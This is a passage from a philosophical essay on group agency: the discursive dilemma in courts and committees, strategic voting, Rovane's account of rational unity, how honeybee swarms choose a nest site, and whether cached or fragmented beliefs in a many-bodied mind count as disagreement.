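Since no rule meets all four conditions, a group that wants to avoid contradiction has to give one of them up. It could drop equal weight and let the presiding judge decide everything, which would make her view the court's view. Or it could rely on its members disagreeing only in certain ways, since *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that some patterns of disagreement never produce the paradox.

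The group could also leave some questions unanswered and require a larger majority to accept an answer. With three questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds is enough to keep the group consistent. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any given answer that the group accepts, so at least one member must accept all of the group's answers. Since her opinions are consistent, the group's answers are too. But the group may have no opinion on some questions. In a court of three, all three judges would have to agree, and the retrial court would have no opinion on anything.

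List and Pettit prefer to relax the fourth condition, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on votes about another. The simplest way is to vote only on the premises. The court votes on the evidence and the confession, then applies the law to the results to decide on a retrial. Most judges find no fault with the evidence, and most find none with the confession, so the court refuses the retrial, although two of its three judges want one.

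A group can even reach a view that all its members reject. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has two votes out of three, so if the company votes on the conditions separately and follows the results, it will give up the pay rise.

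A group can also vote directly on the conclusion. The court then orders the retrial, as most of its judges want, but it can't also adopt the majority's answers about both faults. It has to find at least one fault, and the vote on the retrial doesn't determine which, so the court has no settled opinion about the grounds for its decision.

A third option is feedback, in which the judges take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and then vote on how to remove it. They could find that the evidence was inadmissible, find that the confession was forced or refuse the retrial. The court's view then depends much less closely on the judges' original opinions, because two courts with identical first votes may repair them differently. The second vote can also go wrong because, as Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, majority preferences among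 three or more options may run in a circle. If judge A prefers the three repairs in the order listed above, B prefers the second, then the third, then the first, and C prefers the third, then the first, then the second, then for every repair there is another that two of the judges prefer.

### Pettit's case for group agents

A group usually has a reason to care about consistency. Pettit gives the example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide about other spending. One member opposes the tax rise and would pay for defence by cutting elsewhere. Another also opposes it, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's plan is consistent, but if the party follows the majority each time, it is committed to spending more on everything without raising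 taxes. The party couldn't carry out that programme, and Pettit thinks it would become a laughing-stock.

Pettit argues that a group pursuing a purpose over time has to make judgments about how to achieve it, and that these judgments build up and eventually bear on a new question, as the party's first two votes do in September. If the group settles each question separately by its members' current votes, it risks adopting policies that work against each other. He concludes that the group has to correct its judgments as a group, usually by letting past decisions constrain new ones and occasionally by revoking a past decision. He calls this "collectivizing reason".

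A group that does this has what Pettit calls rational unity. It keeps its opinions and aims consistent and uses them together as a single point of view. Pettit requires this only "within feasible limits" and under favourable conditions, which is all we can ask of people too. Since such a group acts on its goals in light of its representations, and revises those representations for good reasons, he sees no ground for denying that it is an agent.

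Counting a group's opinion as well as its members' opinions does not always count the members twice, because a group can hold an opinion that none of its members holds. Pettit's company judges that it should give up the pay rise, though nobody in it thinks so. When the chair announces the result, no worker yet intends to carry it out. This case does not fit Anthony Quinton's account of group opinions. He argued that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most workers are.

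Pettit doesn't infer that the company has some extra mental substance. All the workers' opinions, together with their acceptance of the procedure, fix the company's opinions. Nor does the mismatch prove agency on its own, since a spreadsheet could return the same answer from the same votes. The answer is the company's opinion because the company acts on it, by buying the guard, withholding the pay rise and treating the matter as settled when it plans next year's budget.

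Many groups don't hold a view of their own. Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. We don't accuse the public of inconsistency as we would a political party, because the public has no procedure for reconciling these opinions and nobody expects it to have one. The same three opinions can therefore belong to a party with a view of its own or to a crowd without one, depending on how the group responds when they conflict.

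Pettit's group agents have opinions only on matters that concern their purpose, and he describes them as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He also thinks that individual members always decide for themselves whether to act for the group. Carol Rovane agrees that groups can be persons, but she gives groups and their members a more equal standing.

### Does every group owe us coherence?

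In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager, the legal scholars who first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, doubt that we should expect the same coherence from a group as from a person. An ideally thoughtful person could make all her reasons consistent with all her decisions. A group facing a case like the retrial can vote on its reasons or on its decision, but if it votes on both, it may contradict itself. They conclude that "perfect integrity is impossible for groups", so anyone who demands coherence of a group has to explain which part of that coherence matters and why.

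Sometimes the members' reasons don't matter to the group's decision. Three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro and Lisa prefers the rib restaurant, each because she thinks the food there is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but doesn't much care about it, and votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. If they voted first on what to judge by, food would win, and if they then voted on where the food is better, the rib restaurant would win. Making them eat there would be bizarre when two of the three want to go to the bistro.

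Factual questions are harder. In another of their examples, a panel of three must decide whether to recommend drastic cuts in car emissions. All three agree that the cuts are justified only if dangerous warming is otherwise coming and no new technology will prevent it. X accepts both points, Y rejects only the second, and Z rejects only the first. A majority therefore accepts each point, which favours the cuts, but a direct vote on the cuts rejects them two to one.

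Kornhauser and Sager argue that which vote we should trust depends on how sure the panel members are. Suppose X is 70% confident of each point and treats them as independent. Her confidence that the cuts are needed is then

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

so she should narrowly oppose them, although she says yes to both premises. The vote on the conclusion is now unanimously against, while the vote on the premises comes out in favour as before. They also cite a proof by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that, if the judges are equally reliable on each issue, neither procedure is always better at finding the truth.

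Group-agent realists, who hold that some groups are agents in their own right, can accept most of this. Friends choosing a restaurant aren't a group agent, and Pettit, who never said they were, requires coherence only from groups that pursue a purpose over time. He also allows a group to restore consistency by giving up a premise, so the premises don't always have to determine the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager themselves want judges to hold a further vote on which procedure to use in a given case, which looks like another way for a court to settle on a view.

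Legislatures are more of a problem for Pettit. They usually pass laws one at a time, and Kornhauser and Sager imagine three laws that rest on incompatible reasons. The first makes sense only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. A legislature could pass all three without noticing the conflict. The realist should probably admit that this legislature has no single view about A or B, even if it has a consistent view about what the law now requires.

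### Members who vote strategically

So far the members have all voted honestly. Moen argues that they often won't, and that this undermines the case for treating the group as an agent. He imagines a committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, which she should get only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks she is both, B thinks she is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the reverse.

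If the committee decides by premises and everyone is honest, she gets tenure, because each premise has two votes. But if B and C mainly care about the result, B can vote that her research is poor and C can vote that her teaching is poor. The committee will then turn her down, as it would have if it had decided by conclusion. If B and C care more about getting the reasons right, she gets tenure under both procedures, because when the committee decides by conclusion they can vote for tenure against their own judgment to protect its findings on research and teaching. So the outcome depends on what the members care about, and the procedure that was supposed to give the committee a mind of its own doesn't change it.

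*Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) describes a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote against the claim about warming, and the party officially denies something that every member believes. Like List and Pettit, Moen counts a system as an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has mostly true beliefs and acts sensibly on them. Somebody who assumed this about the party would expect it to accept the evidence. To understand why it doesn't, we have to look at how its members vote and why.

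This example is weaker than it looks because the same two members also reject the claim that warming would commit the party to cutting emissions. An honest vote would therefore have given them a consistent result and the policy they wanted. Lying about the science only protects them if another member changes sides, though members who don't know how the others will vote may well want that protection.

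Realists can also answer more generally that a group is still one agent when its members vote dishonestly. Moen grants that strategic voting leaves the group's opinions consistent, and the tenure committee still has a verdict and acts on it. However dishonestly its members voted, the committee's recorded opinions are a good guide to whether it will write the rejection letter or defend its findings on appeal. Similarly, a person whose friends lie to her has false beliefs but is still one agent.

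An obvious reply is that her friends aren't parts of her, whereas B and C are parts of the committee. Moen thinks people and groups differ in just this way. A woman called Linda might talk herself out of believing in climate change so that she can keep flying, but no little agents inside her know the truth and hide it. That seems right about Linda, though if Schechter is right about split-brain patients, some people do have agents as parts. Realists could accept the contrast and still deny that a group stops being an agent when some of its parts deceive it.

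Groups can also try to remove the incentive to lie. List and Pettit suggest matching the procedure to what members care about, or encouraging members to respect one another for voting honestly. Moen replies that under the first remedy, members' preferences still determine the outcome, and that the second works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and disapprove of lying. They are unlikely to disapprove when most of them like the result. List and Pettit admit that the right motives are hard to produce, but the difficulty will vary from group to group. Moen agrees that where members vote honestly on each question, the procedure matters and the group controls its opinions.

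### Agents that are not fully rational

Flanagan accepts that groups are agents but denies that they have to be rational in the way people are. He takes the theorem to mean that the intentions we attribute to groups can't all be both rational and determined by applying a rule, such as majority vote, to the members' attitudes. List and Pettit require group intentions to be rational, so they conclude that some don't follow from such a rule, whereas Flanagan holds that they all do.

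Flanagan argues from how we find out what a group intends. An individual can tell us what she intends, and we can believe her without knowing anything about her brain. A group can speak only through its members. A spokesperson can report what the group has decided, but she ultimately has to learn it from how the members voted and what their votes count as deciding. Flanagan concludes that we can identify a group's intention only by using a rule for turning votes into decisions. Since no such rule in ordinary use guarantees rational results, some group intentions are not fully rational.

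Flanagan finds support in how people talk about courts. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), a majority of the United States Supreme Court agreed on the decision, but the judges' published reasons didn't form a consistent position. Justice Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Nobody took this to mean that the Court had made no decision. Flanagan does think groups need minimal rationality. If a committee preferred the first of three plans to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, we would hesitate to say it intended any of them.

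On Flanagan's view, the retrial court could find no fault, order a retrial and still be one agent. For Pettit, a court that did this habitually wouldn't be an agent at all, and there would be only the three judges.

Realists can challenge the claim that we need a rule to know a group's mind. We attribute goals and beliefs to a dog by watching what it does, even though it never tells us anything. Similarly, if a company buys land beside a port, hires marine engineers and applies for a dredging licence, we can work out that it plans to build a terminal without knowing how its board votes. Flanagan holds that a group can neither speak nor behave on its own behalf. But a group that acts through its employees is still acting. If it weren't, there would be no group intentions to identify.

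They can also reply that the Supreme Court in *Tidewater* reached a decision without settling on its reasons, as normally happens when a group decides by conclusion. The Court then lacks an opinion rather than holding two contradictory ones. Flanagan allows that a group which takes a trial vote, notices a contradiction and votes on how to remove it would presumably form rational intentions by a rule. He objects that courts and most other groups don't work this way. If so, their irrationality comes from their procedures, which they could change.

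## What makes conflicting opinions belong to one agent?

Two neighbours can disagree for years about whether the council will widen their road without either of them reasoning badly. But if one of them noticed that she held both opinions herself, she would have a contradiction to resolve.

Perhaps conflicting opinions belong to one agent if the conflict is a fault that the agent ought to repair, and to two agents if they may leave it unresolved. The earlier cases fit this proposal. Lewis corrected his picture of Princeton once he noticed the conflict in it, and Pettit expects a court that has contradicted itself, as in the retrial case, to reconsider. The neighbours need not reconsider unless one of them learns something new.

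### Rovane's account

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, gives a detailed version of this proposal. She defines an agent as just a body of thoughts and actions that fall under a commitment to rational unity. Such an agent accepts that it ought to get rid of contradictions among its beliefs, accept what those beliefs imply, and rank its options without going round in a circle. It does this to work out what it would be best to do in light of all its own beliefs and values, and only those.

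The neighbours are two agents because neither has to make her beliefs consistent with the other's. One may have a reason to listen to the other, but it has to come from something she already believes or values, such as a belief that the other used to work for the council. Ignoring her neighbour might be rude or even wrong, but it need not be irrational.

Like the commitments that Coliva describes, this one can survive frequent failures, as long as the agent is ready to criticise itself for them.

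The definition doesn't mention a body or a brain. Rovane thinks people take on the commitment because their projects require it, and that each project determines which thoughts have to fit together. Small children act on whatever they want at the moment. A child who starts saving for a bicycle has to weigh today's sweets against the plan, and so begins to have a point of view that lasts longer than a moment. A career or a family may later extend that point of view across most of her life, but nothing guarantees it. Rovane concludes that every agent is a product of effort and will.

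An agent can therefore be smaller than a human being. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) describes a girl from a very traditional immigrant home in New York who attends an elite public high school. If she deliberates from one point of view at home and from another at school, then in Rovane's view she may literally be two agents. They would be distinct because her parents could argue with one and her teachers with the other, even though the two would share many beliefs, as most separate people do.

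An agent can also be larger than a human being. When Robert Oppenheimer directed the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them not to arrive with conclusions they wanted to defend. He asked them to pool their findings, including some that individual scientists doubted, and work out together what the findings meant. Rovane thinks the scientists then deliberated as one agent.

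The account may seem circular. I am responsible for repairing a contradiction only if both beliefs are mine, but both seem to be mine only if I am committed to making them consistent. Rovane replies that the commitment doesn't need an owner separate from the thoughts, because it consists in how they relate to one another. For example, someone decides in the autumn to give a paper in January, expects to remember the decision, and in January treats it as a reason to go. We can recognise this pattern without first deciding who the agent is, though its boundaries may be vague.

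### Why voting is not enough

Rovane agrees with Pettit and List that groups can be agents, but finds their way of showing it peculiar. They begin with procedures that combine members' votes, show that these can produce contradictions, and then refine the procedures. Rovane thinks the problem is the votes themselves. People often vote the same way for different reasons, and those reasons will lead them to vote differently on other questions.

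Her example is her own department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some of her colleagues wanted two foreign languages, some wanted a "serious" logic requirement, and some wanted nothing but a dissertation. If they had voted on each requirement separately, they might have ended up with an incoherent set. They could have avoided this by voting on complete packages. But if a student had then asked why she had to learn German, the director of graduate studies could only have told her that most of the staff voted for that package, for various reasons.

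Rovane thinks the department can have reasons of its own only if it deliberates as a whole. Its members pool every relevant consideration, including that students should be able to read philosophy that is not in English, that a language certificate is worth little unless the standard is high, and that reaching a high standard takes time away from philosophy. They then look for the requirements that make best sense of these considerations together. They also have to apply the same reasoning elsewhere, so if an easy language exam is pointless, they have to ask whether an easy logic exam is pointless too.

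This is a good description of what a group needs to explain its decisions, but the group may still need to vote. Its members can agree on which considerations matter and still disagree about how much each one matters. Somebody then has to settle the weights, and in a department of equals that may well take a vote. Rovane allows that a group might vote on packages with stated reasons, provided that the reasons bind its later decisions, though she would call that deliberation. Pettit's groups are similar, since they let past judgments constrain new ones.

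### Do members shrink when they join a group?

Pettit and List call human beings natural persons, and hold that each of us remains one whole agent whatever groups we join. Rovane denies this. She personally opposed every standard requirement except the dissertation, but in a department meeting she helped to work out which language requirement would be best. That thinking began from the department's considerations and led to the department's decision. She concludes that it belonged to the department and was literally not hers, although it took place in her brain. Her own point of view included only the rest of her thinking, which made it "somewhat smaller than human size".

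Rovane calls this rational fragmentation. It differs from Lewis's fragmentation because he had to correct his maps when they conflicted, whereas Rovane has no duty to reconcile the department's view with her own. A difference between the two views is therefore no more a fault than the neighbours' disagreement.

Rovane allows one exception, which she takes from Rousseau. If a political community exists only to protect its citizens' lives and liberty, each citizen can pursue the community's goal as a means to their own ends, so when they think for the community they are also thinking for themselves. But orchestras and teams of scientists usually have aims of their own, and she thinks their members typically fragment.

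Pettit and List find it "little short of comic" that one human being might contain several independent voices. Rovane reasonably answers that this is not an argument. But there is a better reason to doubt her conclusion that people become smaller agents when they join a group. A barrister reasons from her client's instructions and acts on the results, yet she is still the one reasoning. Rovane also explains how a department member can coherently go along with a decision she would not have made herself. The member may believe that it is better for the department to exist than not, and better for it to deliberate than to take orders from anyone, including her. That looks like the judgement of a single person who has considered both her own opinion and the department's. She can consistently think that requiring one language is best, all things considered, and that she would require none if it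 were up to her. We can therefore accept Rovane's account of what unites an agent and still doubt that members become smaller agents.

### Three rival criteria

Another approach is based on how the opinions are causally connected. John Locke held that the same person could wake up in a different body if the same consciousness continued there. Derek Parfit later treated a person as nothing but a series of events with the right psychological connections, such as that between an experience and a later memory of it. In this tradition, conflicting opinions belong to one agent if they interact closely enough with each other and with the same memories and plans, whether or not anyone sees the conflict as a fault. Christine Korsgaard objected that Parfit's account leaves out the fact that persons act.

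Korsgaard argues that a human being has to be unified at any given time because they have only one body to act with. More generally, we might say that opinions belong to one agent if they guide action towards one set of goals, and some researchers now count AI systems this way. Rovane replies that coordinated movement is not enough for rational unity. Many animals coordinate their movements but can't deliberate, and split-brain patients soon regain normal coordination in everyday life.

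Another criterion, which List and Pettit share with Moen, is how well we can predict something's behavior by treating it as one agent. Daniel Dennett calls treating something this way "taking the intentional stance". List defends group agents partly by arguing that our best theories of how firms behave in markets treat each firm as an agent, and that we should provisionally take those theories at face value.

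Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, doubts that predictive success shows that firms have the kind of beliefs people have. A human belief belongs to a network that also includes hope, fear, memory and dreaming, while a model of a firm may borrow only a small part of that psychology. The model may predict well even if what it calls a "belief" is something else. Successful prediction can therefore show that it is useful to treat several things as one agent without showing whether that agent has opinions.

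### Three human cases

The criteria often agree, but not always:

| | Rational unity | Causal interaction | One set of goals | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent person | One | One | One, if goals may compete | One |
| Person who keeps two beliefs apart | One or two | One | Probably one | One |
| Two negotiators | Two | Unclear | Two | Usually two |
| Bee swarm | None, on the strict version | One | One | One |

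The ambivalent person, the woman torn over whether her brother lied, is one agent on Rovane's account because the conflict bothers her and she wants to resolve it. Her opinions also constantly affect each other. Only the goal criterion causes difficulty, because she wants both to confront her brother and to keep the peace. The criterion has to allow one agent to have competing goals, as long as the same system chooses between them.

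Suppose the geologist has kept two beliefs apart for years, dating the canyon by its rocks at work and by scripture at church, and a student asks her how both dates can be right. If she feels she owes him an answer, the conflict is a fault by her own standards, and she is one agent on Rovane's account even if she never finds the answer. If she sees nothing to explain because she regards the laboratory and the church as separate undertakings, she may be two agents, as the schoolgirl may be.

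The other criteria favour treating the geologist as one agent. Her two beliefs hardly affect each other, but both draw on the same memories, language and knowledge of how to get to the canyon. She wants to be honest and to look after her children wherever she is. We can predict her answers if we know where she is, and it is simpler to posit one agent with two conflicting beliefs than two agents who share nearly all their beliefs.

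Suppose Anna is selling a house to Ben. She believes the roof will last ten years, and he believes it won't. They agree on a price and sign the contract. They still disagree about the roof, but neither is making a mistake by leaving that unresolved. They also have different goals, since Anna wants a high price and Ben a low one. It is less clear how the causal criterion applies to them. During an hour of bargaining, Anna's opinions may affect Ben's far more than the geologist's two opinions about the canyon's date have affected each other. Supporters of the criterion need to say how much interaction, and of what kind, is enough for opinions to belong to one agent.

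Prediction gives a surprising result here. Suppose that Anna would accept anything above £290,000, Ben would pay anything below £310,000, and both care only about the money. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that a bargain that meets a few plausible conditions will maximise the product of the two sides' gains. In thousands of pounds, a price of 300 gives

(300 − 290) × (310 − 300) = 100

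while a price of 295 gives only 5 × 15 = 75. An outsider could predict the price by imagining a single agent who wanted this product to be as large as possible. But a single agent would have no reason to bluff, and Anna and Ben both bluff. We need two agents to predict how they bargain, even if one is enough to predict the price.

### How a swarm chooses a home

When a crowded honeybee colony divides in late spring, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a promising hollow returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate the site's direction and distance. At first, different scouts dance for different sites. Few bees can compare sites, because most never visit any and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve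 the Study*.

In American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006), the biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues explain how the swarm settles. A scout dances longer for a better site, but after each further visit she cuts her dance by about 15 circuits, until she stops. If one scout starts with 90 circuits and another with 30, their totals are

90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315

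30 + 15 = 45

A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference overall. The better site attracts more recruits, who also dance for it, while support for the other sites fades. About 80% of the time, a scout who finishes dancing for a site gives up dancing altogether. Most supporters of a losing site stop before they have followed a dance for another one, so a rival can't have persuaded them to stop.

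*How Bees Argue*, a blog post about Seeley's book *Honeybee Democracy*, describes how a swarm can appear to agree strongly without any particular bee having to give up her opinion. Scouts sometimes head-butt bees that dance for other sites, and a scout usually stops dancing after about ten blows, but she hasn't necessarily concluded that her site was worse.

A swarm can take off before its dancers agree on a site. When Seeley and his colleagues offered swarms two identical, excellent nest boxes, the swarms routinely left while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. A quorum at one box triggered the departure. Once about 15 bees were there together, the scouts at that box returned to the cluster and roused the other bees for flight. To test this, the researchers placed five boxes close together, which spread out the scouts. The four swarms they tested took an average of 442 minutes to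 leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box.

A swarm needs more agreement to fly away than to take off. According to American Scientist, swarms that took off while their scouts were dancing strongly for several sites could not fly away. They had to settle again, and the scouts kept dancing until one site predominated.

This looks like repair, but nothing in the swarm judges that it ought to be consistent or criticises itself for failing. Rovane's account covers only agents that can do these things, so by her account neither the swarm nor a single bee is an agent. That is too strict for our purposes, since we have not required agents to be able to reflect. We could weaken her account to say that one agent reliably removes contradictions that prevent it from acting. The swarm then qualifies, but Anna and Ben may too, because they work to remove any disagreement that prevents a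 sale. We therefore also need the goal criterion to tell the two cases apart. Ben can walk away and buy another house, whereas a scout has no separate home to look for.

### A swarm as one learner

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes a model that treats the whole colony as the organism that responds to nest-site quality. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proving that a swarm that follows a simple imitation rule is mathematically equivalent to a single agent that learns by trial and error.

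In their model, each bee supports one site, estimates its quality and advertises it at a rate proportional to that estimate. She then switches to the first site she sees another bee advertise. Suppose that half the bees support site A, which has quality 0.9, and half support site B, which has quality 0.3. Site A's share of the advertising is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

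so 75% of the bees support A in the next round. The same calculation gives 90% in the round after that and about 96% in the next. No bee has compared the two sites.

Now imagine a single learner with two levers to pull, one that pays 0.9 on average and one that pays 0.3. It starts by choosing each lever half the time. After each pull, it becomes more likely to choose the lever it has just pulled, and the increase is larger when the reward is larger. Soma and colleagues show that the expected change in its probability of choosing A is

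change = p × (q − v) / v

where p is the current probability, q is the average reward from A and v is the average reward from its current mix of choices. Here the change is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.25, which takes the learner from 50% to 75%, exactly like the swarm. The proportion of bees that support a site plays the same role as the learner's probability of choosing it, and each bee acts as one trial.

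The proof assumes infinitely many bees that mix thoroughly, but in simulations with ten sites, a swarm of 500 followed the formula closely. Much smaller swarms often settled on an inferior site. The model also leaves out much of what real bees do, including finding sites for themselves, interrupting one another's dances and stopping at a quorum.

Scouts in a honeybee swarm copy others when they choose which site to inspect, but each judges the site for herself before she advertises it. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) simulated 200 scouts choosing among five sites. They varied how closely the scouts followed one another's dances and how often they danced for a site without judging it themselves. The swarm was reliable only when scouts both paid attention to the dances and mostly judged the sites independently. If scouts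 copied each other's enthusiasm for a site as well as the choice of which site to visit, errors could spread.

If prediction is our criterion, the equivalence strongly supports treating the swarm as one agent. It also shows how disagreement among the members can become indecision in the whole. A swarm split 75 to 25 corresponds to a learner that tries A three times out of four. That learner is undecided, rather than believing both that A is best and that B is best. Aleph was undecided in much the same way when it turned its robots' disagreement about the flowers into a credence.

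But being mathematically equivalent to a learner can't be enough to make a group an agent. Soma and colleagues prove a similar result for a rule in which individuals copy others according to their success, and note that the same rule can model natural selection. If equivalence were enough, a population of finches whose beaks changed over many generations would be a single agent with opinions. The swarm has a better claim to agency because it acts on what it has learned when thousands of bees fly to one tree.

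### People who live with their contradictions

Many people leave their contradictions unresolved, which seems to count against Rovane's proposal. Walt Whitman wrote, "Do I contradict myself? Very well then I contradict myself." If being one agent requires removing one's contradictions, it may seem that hardly any human being is one agent.

Rovane accepts that agents usually fall short of the ideal. She cares about whether they hold themselves to it. A woman who never fixes her dripping tap may still agree that it needs fixing, and someone may similarly recognise a contradiction but have more urgent things to think about. It can even be reasonable to leave an inconsistency alone, as when an author believes every claim in her book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

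This reply works only if we can tell an unfulfilled commitment from no commitment at all. We could point out a contradiction to someone and see whether she tries to explain it, revises an opinion or admits that something is wrong. Rovane says her question is not empirical and argues from what it means to be an agent, so she does not tell us how often people would pass this test. If someone sincerely shrugged, Rovane's account would allow that this person might be two agents. That is hard to believe if the person shrugs at a single contradiction and otherwise lives as one person. The causal and goal criteria handle this case better.

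### People who resolve each other's

The opposite difficulty is that separate people often work hard to resolve their disagreements. Married couples argue about money until they agree, and scientists spend years trying to convince each other. If trying to resolve a conflict made people one agent, there would be far fewer agents than we think.

Rovane can reply that people may have reasons to help each other without taking on each other's aims. A parent may have good reason to help a child master ballet, but that doesn't give the parent a reason to master it. Ben may try to change Anna's mind about the roof because he wants a lower price. If he fails, his own beliefs are no less consistent than before. If he ignored good evidence that she gave him, he might be at fault for how he treated it, but he could correct that fault and still disagree with her.

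A couple planning a household budget may do more than try to persuade each other. They may pool their information and aims, and accept that the plan has to make sense as a whole. If they set aside the same £2,000 for both a holiday and a new boiler, the budget contains a mistake even if each of them thought only about their own half. On Rovane's account, a couple who plan this way have begun to form one agent for that purpose, though they can remain two people who disagree about everything else.

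## Do cached opinions count as disagreement?

The parts of a scattered mind may not be able to compare their conclusions whenever they like, so one part may act on an answer that the rest gave up an hour ago because the news hasn't reached it. A cached opinion is a stored answer that its holder reuses without working it out again. The term comes from computing, where a cache stores results so that a machine needn't calculate or fetch them twice. LessWrong's glossary entry *Cached Thoughts* applies it to ideas that a person formed in the past and has not re-evaluated since.

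### Why a mind with many bodies needs local stores

In a 2016 blog post on memory in group minds, Schwitzgebel and Herrmann ask where an ancillary mind with 200 bodies would store its knowledge. The tidiest arrangement would store everything in the central computer, on a ship in orbit. A body that bent down to look at a flower would request the species' name from the ship and wait for the reply.

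They argue that this could not work if the bodies did any thinking of their own. To reason from "this is a marsh plant" and "if this is a marsh plant, the ground is wet" to "the ground is wet", a body has to remember the first claim while it considers the second. To pick the flower, it has to remember what it is doing until its hand gets there. Distance also adds a delay. A ship in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a question and its answer take at least 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. A body that needed ten answers in a row to keep its balance would fall over because it would have to wait at least 2.4 seconds for them.

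Each body therefore needs a short-term store for its current task, and perhaps a larger one for things it may need soon. Bulky material, such as a copy of the internet, is better kept once on the ship than 200 times on the ground. The ship can choose what each body carries, because it sees the whole situation, or the body can choose, because that is quicker. A body that has seen a bear might even arrange for information about bears to be sent to another body.

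So two bodies standing side by side may soon have different things in their stores. A noisy link may garble a download, or a body may learn something it hasn't yet reported. Or the ship may change its answer after sending out copies, and a body that is out of contact will still have the old one.

### People have caches too

Humans seem to have a similar problem, even though each has only one body. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that people often store copies of the same belief in several fragments and normally update one fragment at a time. Egan uses fragments to model what a believer does, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum are making a claim about how the mind actually stores information. They suggest that the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change, since correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged.

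In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. The sixth was a correction withdrawing this claim. After a ten-minute distraction, the participants answered questions about the fire. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or the gas. When asked about the toxic fumes, for instance, one answered "Burning paint". Yet more than 90% of those who had read the immediate correction could recall it when asked.

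Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the story and its correction, and used whichever one the question brought to mind. The correction also left the fire unexplained, so some participants may have blamed the paint because they had no better answer, even though they had reason to drop that one.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that most human thinking consists of looking up stored answers. In his essay *Cached Thoughts* (2007), he points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which leaves little time for long chains of reasoning. He tells of a man whose neighbour once remarked that the best way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop, knock those out and repeat. Years later the man wanted to remove his own chimney, remembered the advice and followed it, with predictable results. (The man himself turned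 up in the comments to confirm the story, and called himself "the idiot who tore down a chimney".)

Another reader objected that a computer's cache holds results that somebody has computed at least once, whereas the man had never worked out how to remove a chimney. A third compared cached opinions to the belief of someone who once proved Pythagoras' theorem, has forgotten the proof and still trusts her earlier self. It is hard to say whether a robot's stored answer is more like the man's opinion or the woman's, because the ship worked it out. If the ship and the robot are one agent, the robot is relying on its own earlier reasoning, as the woman does, but if they are two, it is taking somebody else's word, as the man did. So we can't work out the number of agents by asking whose reasoning produced the stored answer, because we would need to know the number to answer that.

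Nobody has time to recheck every answer they have stored, but a group can share the work. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined 100 people who each recheck ten different answers. Together they cover 1,000 answers, and if one in a hundred is wrong, they have only ten corrections to pass on. This would suit a mind with 200 bodies well, as long as the bodies could communicate.

### Is an unexamined answer an opinion?

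Eve believes that birds are cute. She thinks about this when she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and she still believes it when she isn't thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives this example, distinguishes both cases from a third, in which someone has never considered a claim but would accept it at once, such as that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States.

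People often think of a stored belief as a representation kept in memory and recalled when needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and so acquires a belief he can recall later. On this view, a robot that has stored "the bridge is safe" has an opinion about the bridge even while it is busy with a flower. This fits ordinary speech, since we don't say that people lose their opinions when they fall asleep.

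The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi rejects the idea that beliefs are stored items. In a passage quoted in *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing*, she writes that her beliefs are her "present, ongoing take on what is so", and are not stored in her mind the way last week's lecture is stored on her hard drive. Matthew Boyle similarly holds that belief is an act of reason. In *Belief as an Act of Reason*, Koziolek replies that someone may use their rational capacities in believing something without the belief being an activity, much as a dancer uses her training when she holds a pose.

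Hieronymi's comparison helps with the robots because it distinguishes an opinion from a record of one. She may read her lecture as a record of what she thought last week and disagree with it. A robot's log might contain the entry "at nine o'clock the ship rated the bridge safe". That entry is still true after the ship changes its mind, so it doesn't conflict with the ship's new opinion. But if the robot plans its route on the assumption that the bridge is safe, then that is the robot's present opinion, even if it received the rating long ago.

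In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel instead suggests that judgements, not beliefs, come to the front of the mind, and that a belief is a broader pattern in how someone acts and reacts. A robot that announced "the bridge is unsafe" as soon as it received the news, but kept walking towards the bridge, would not yet have fully changed its belief.

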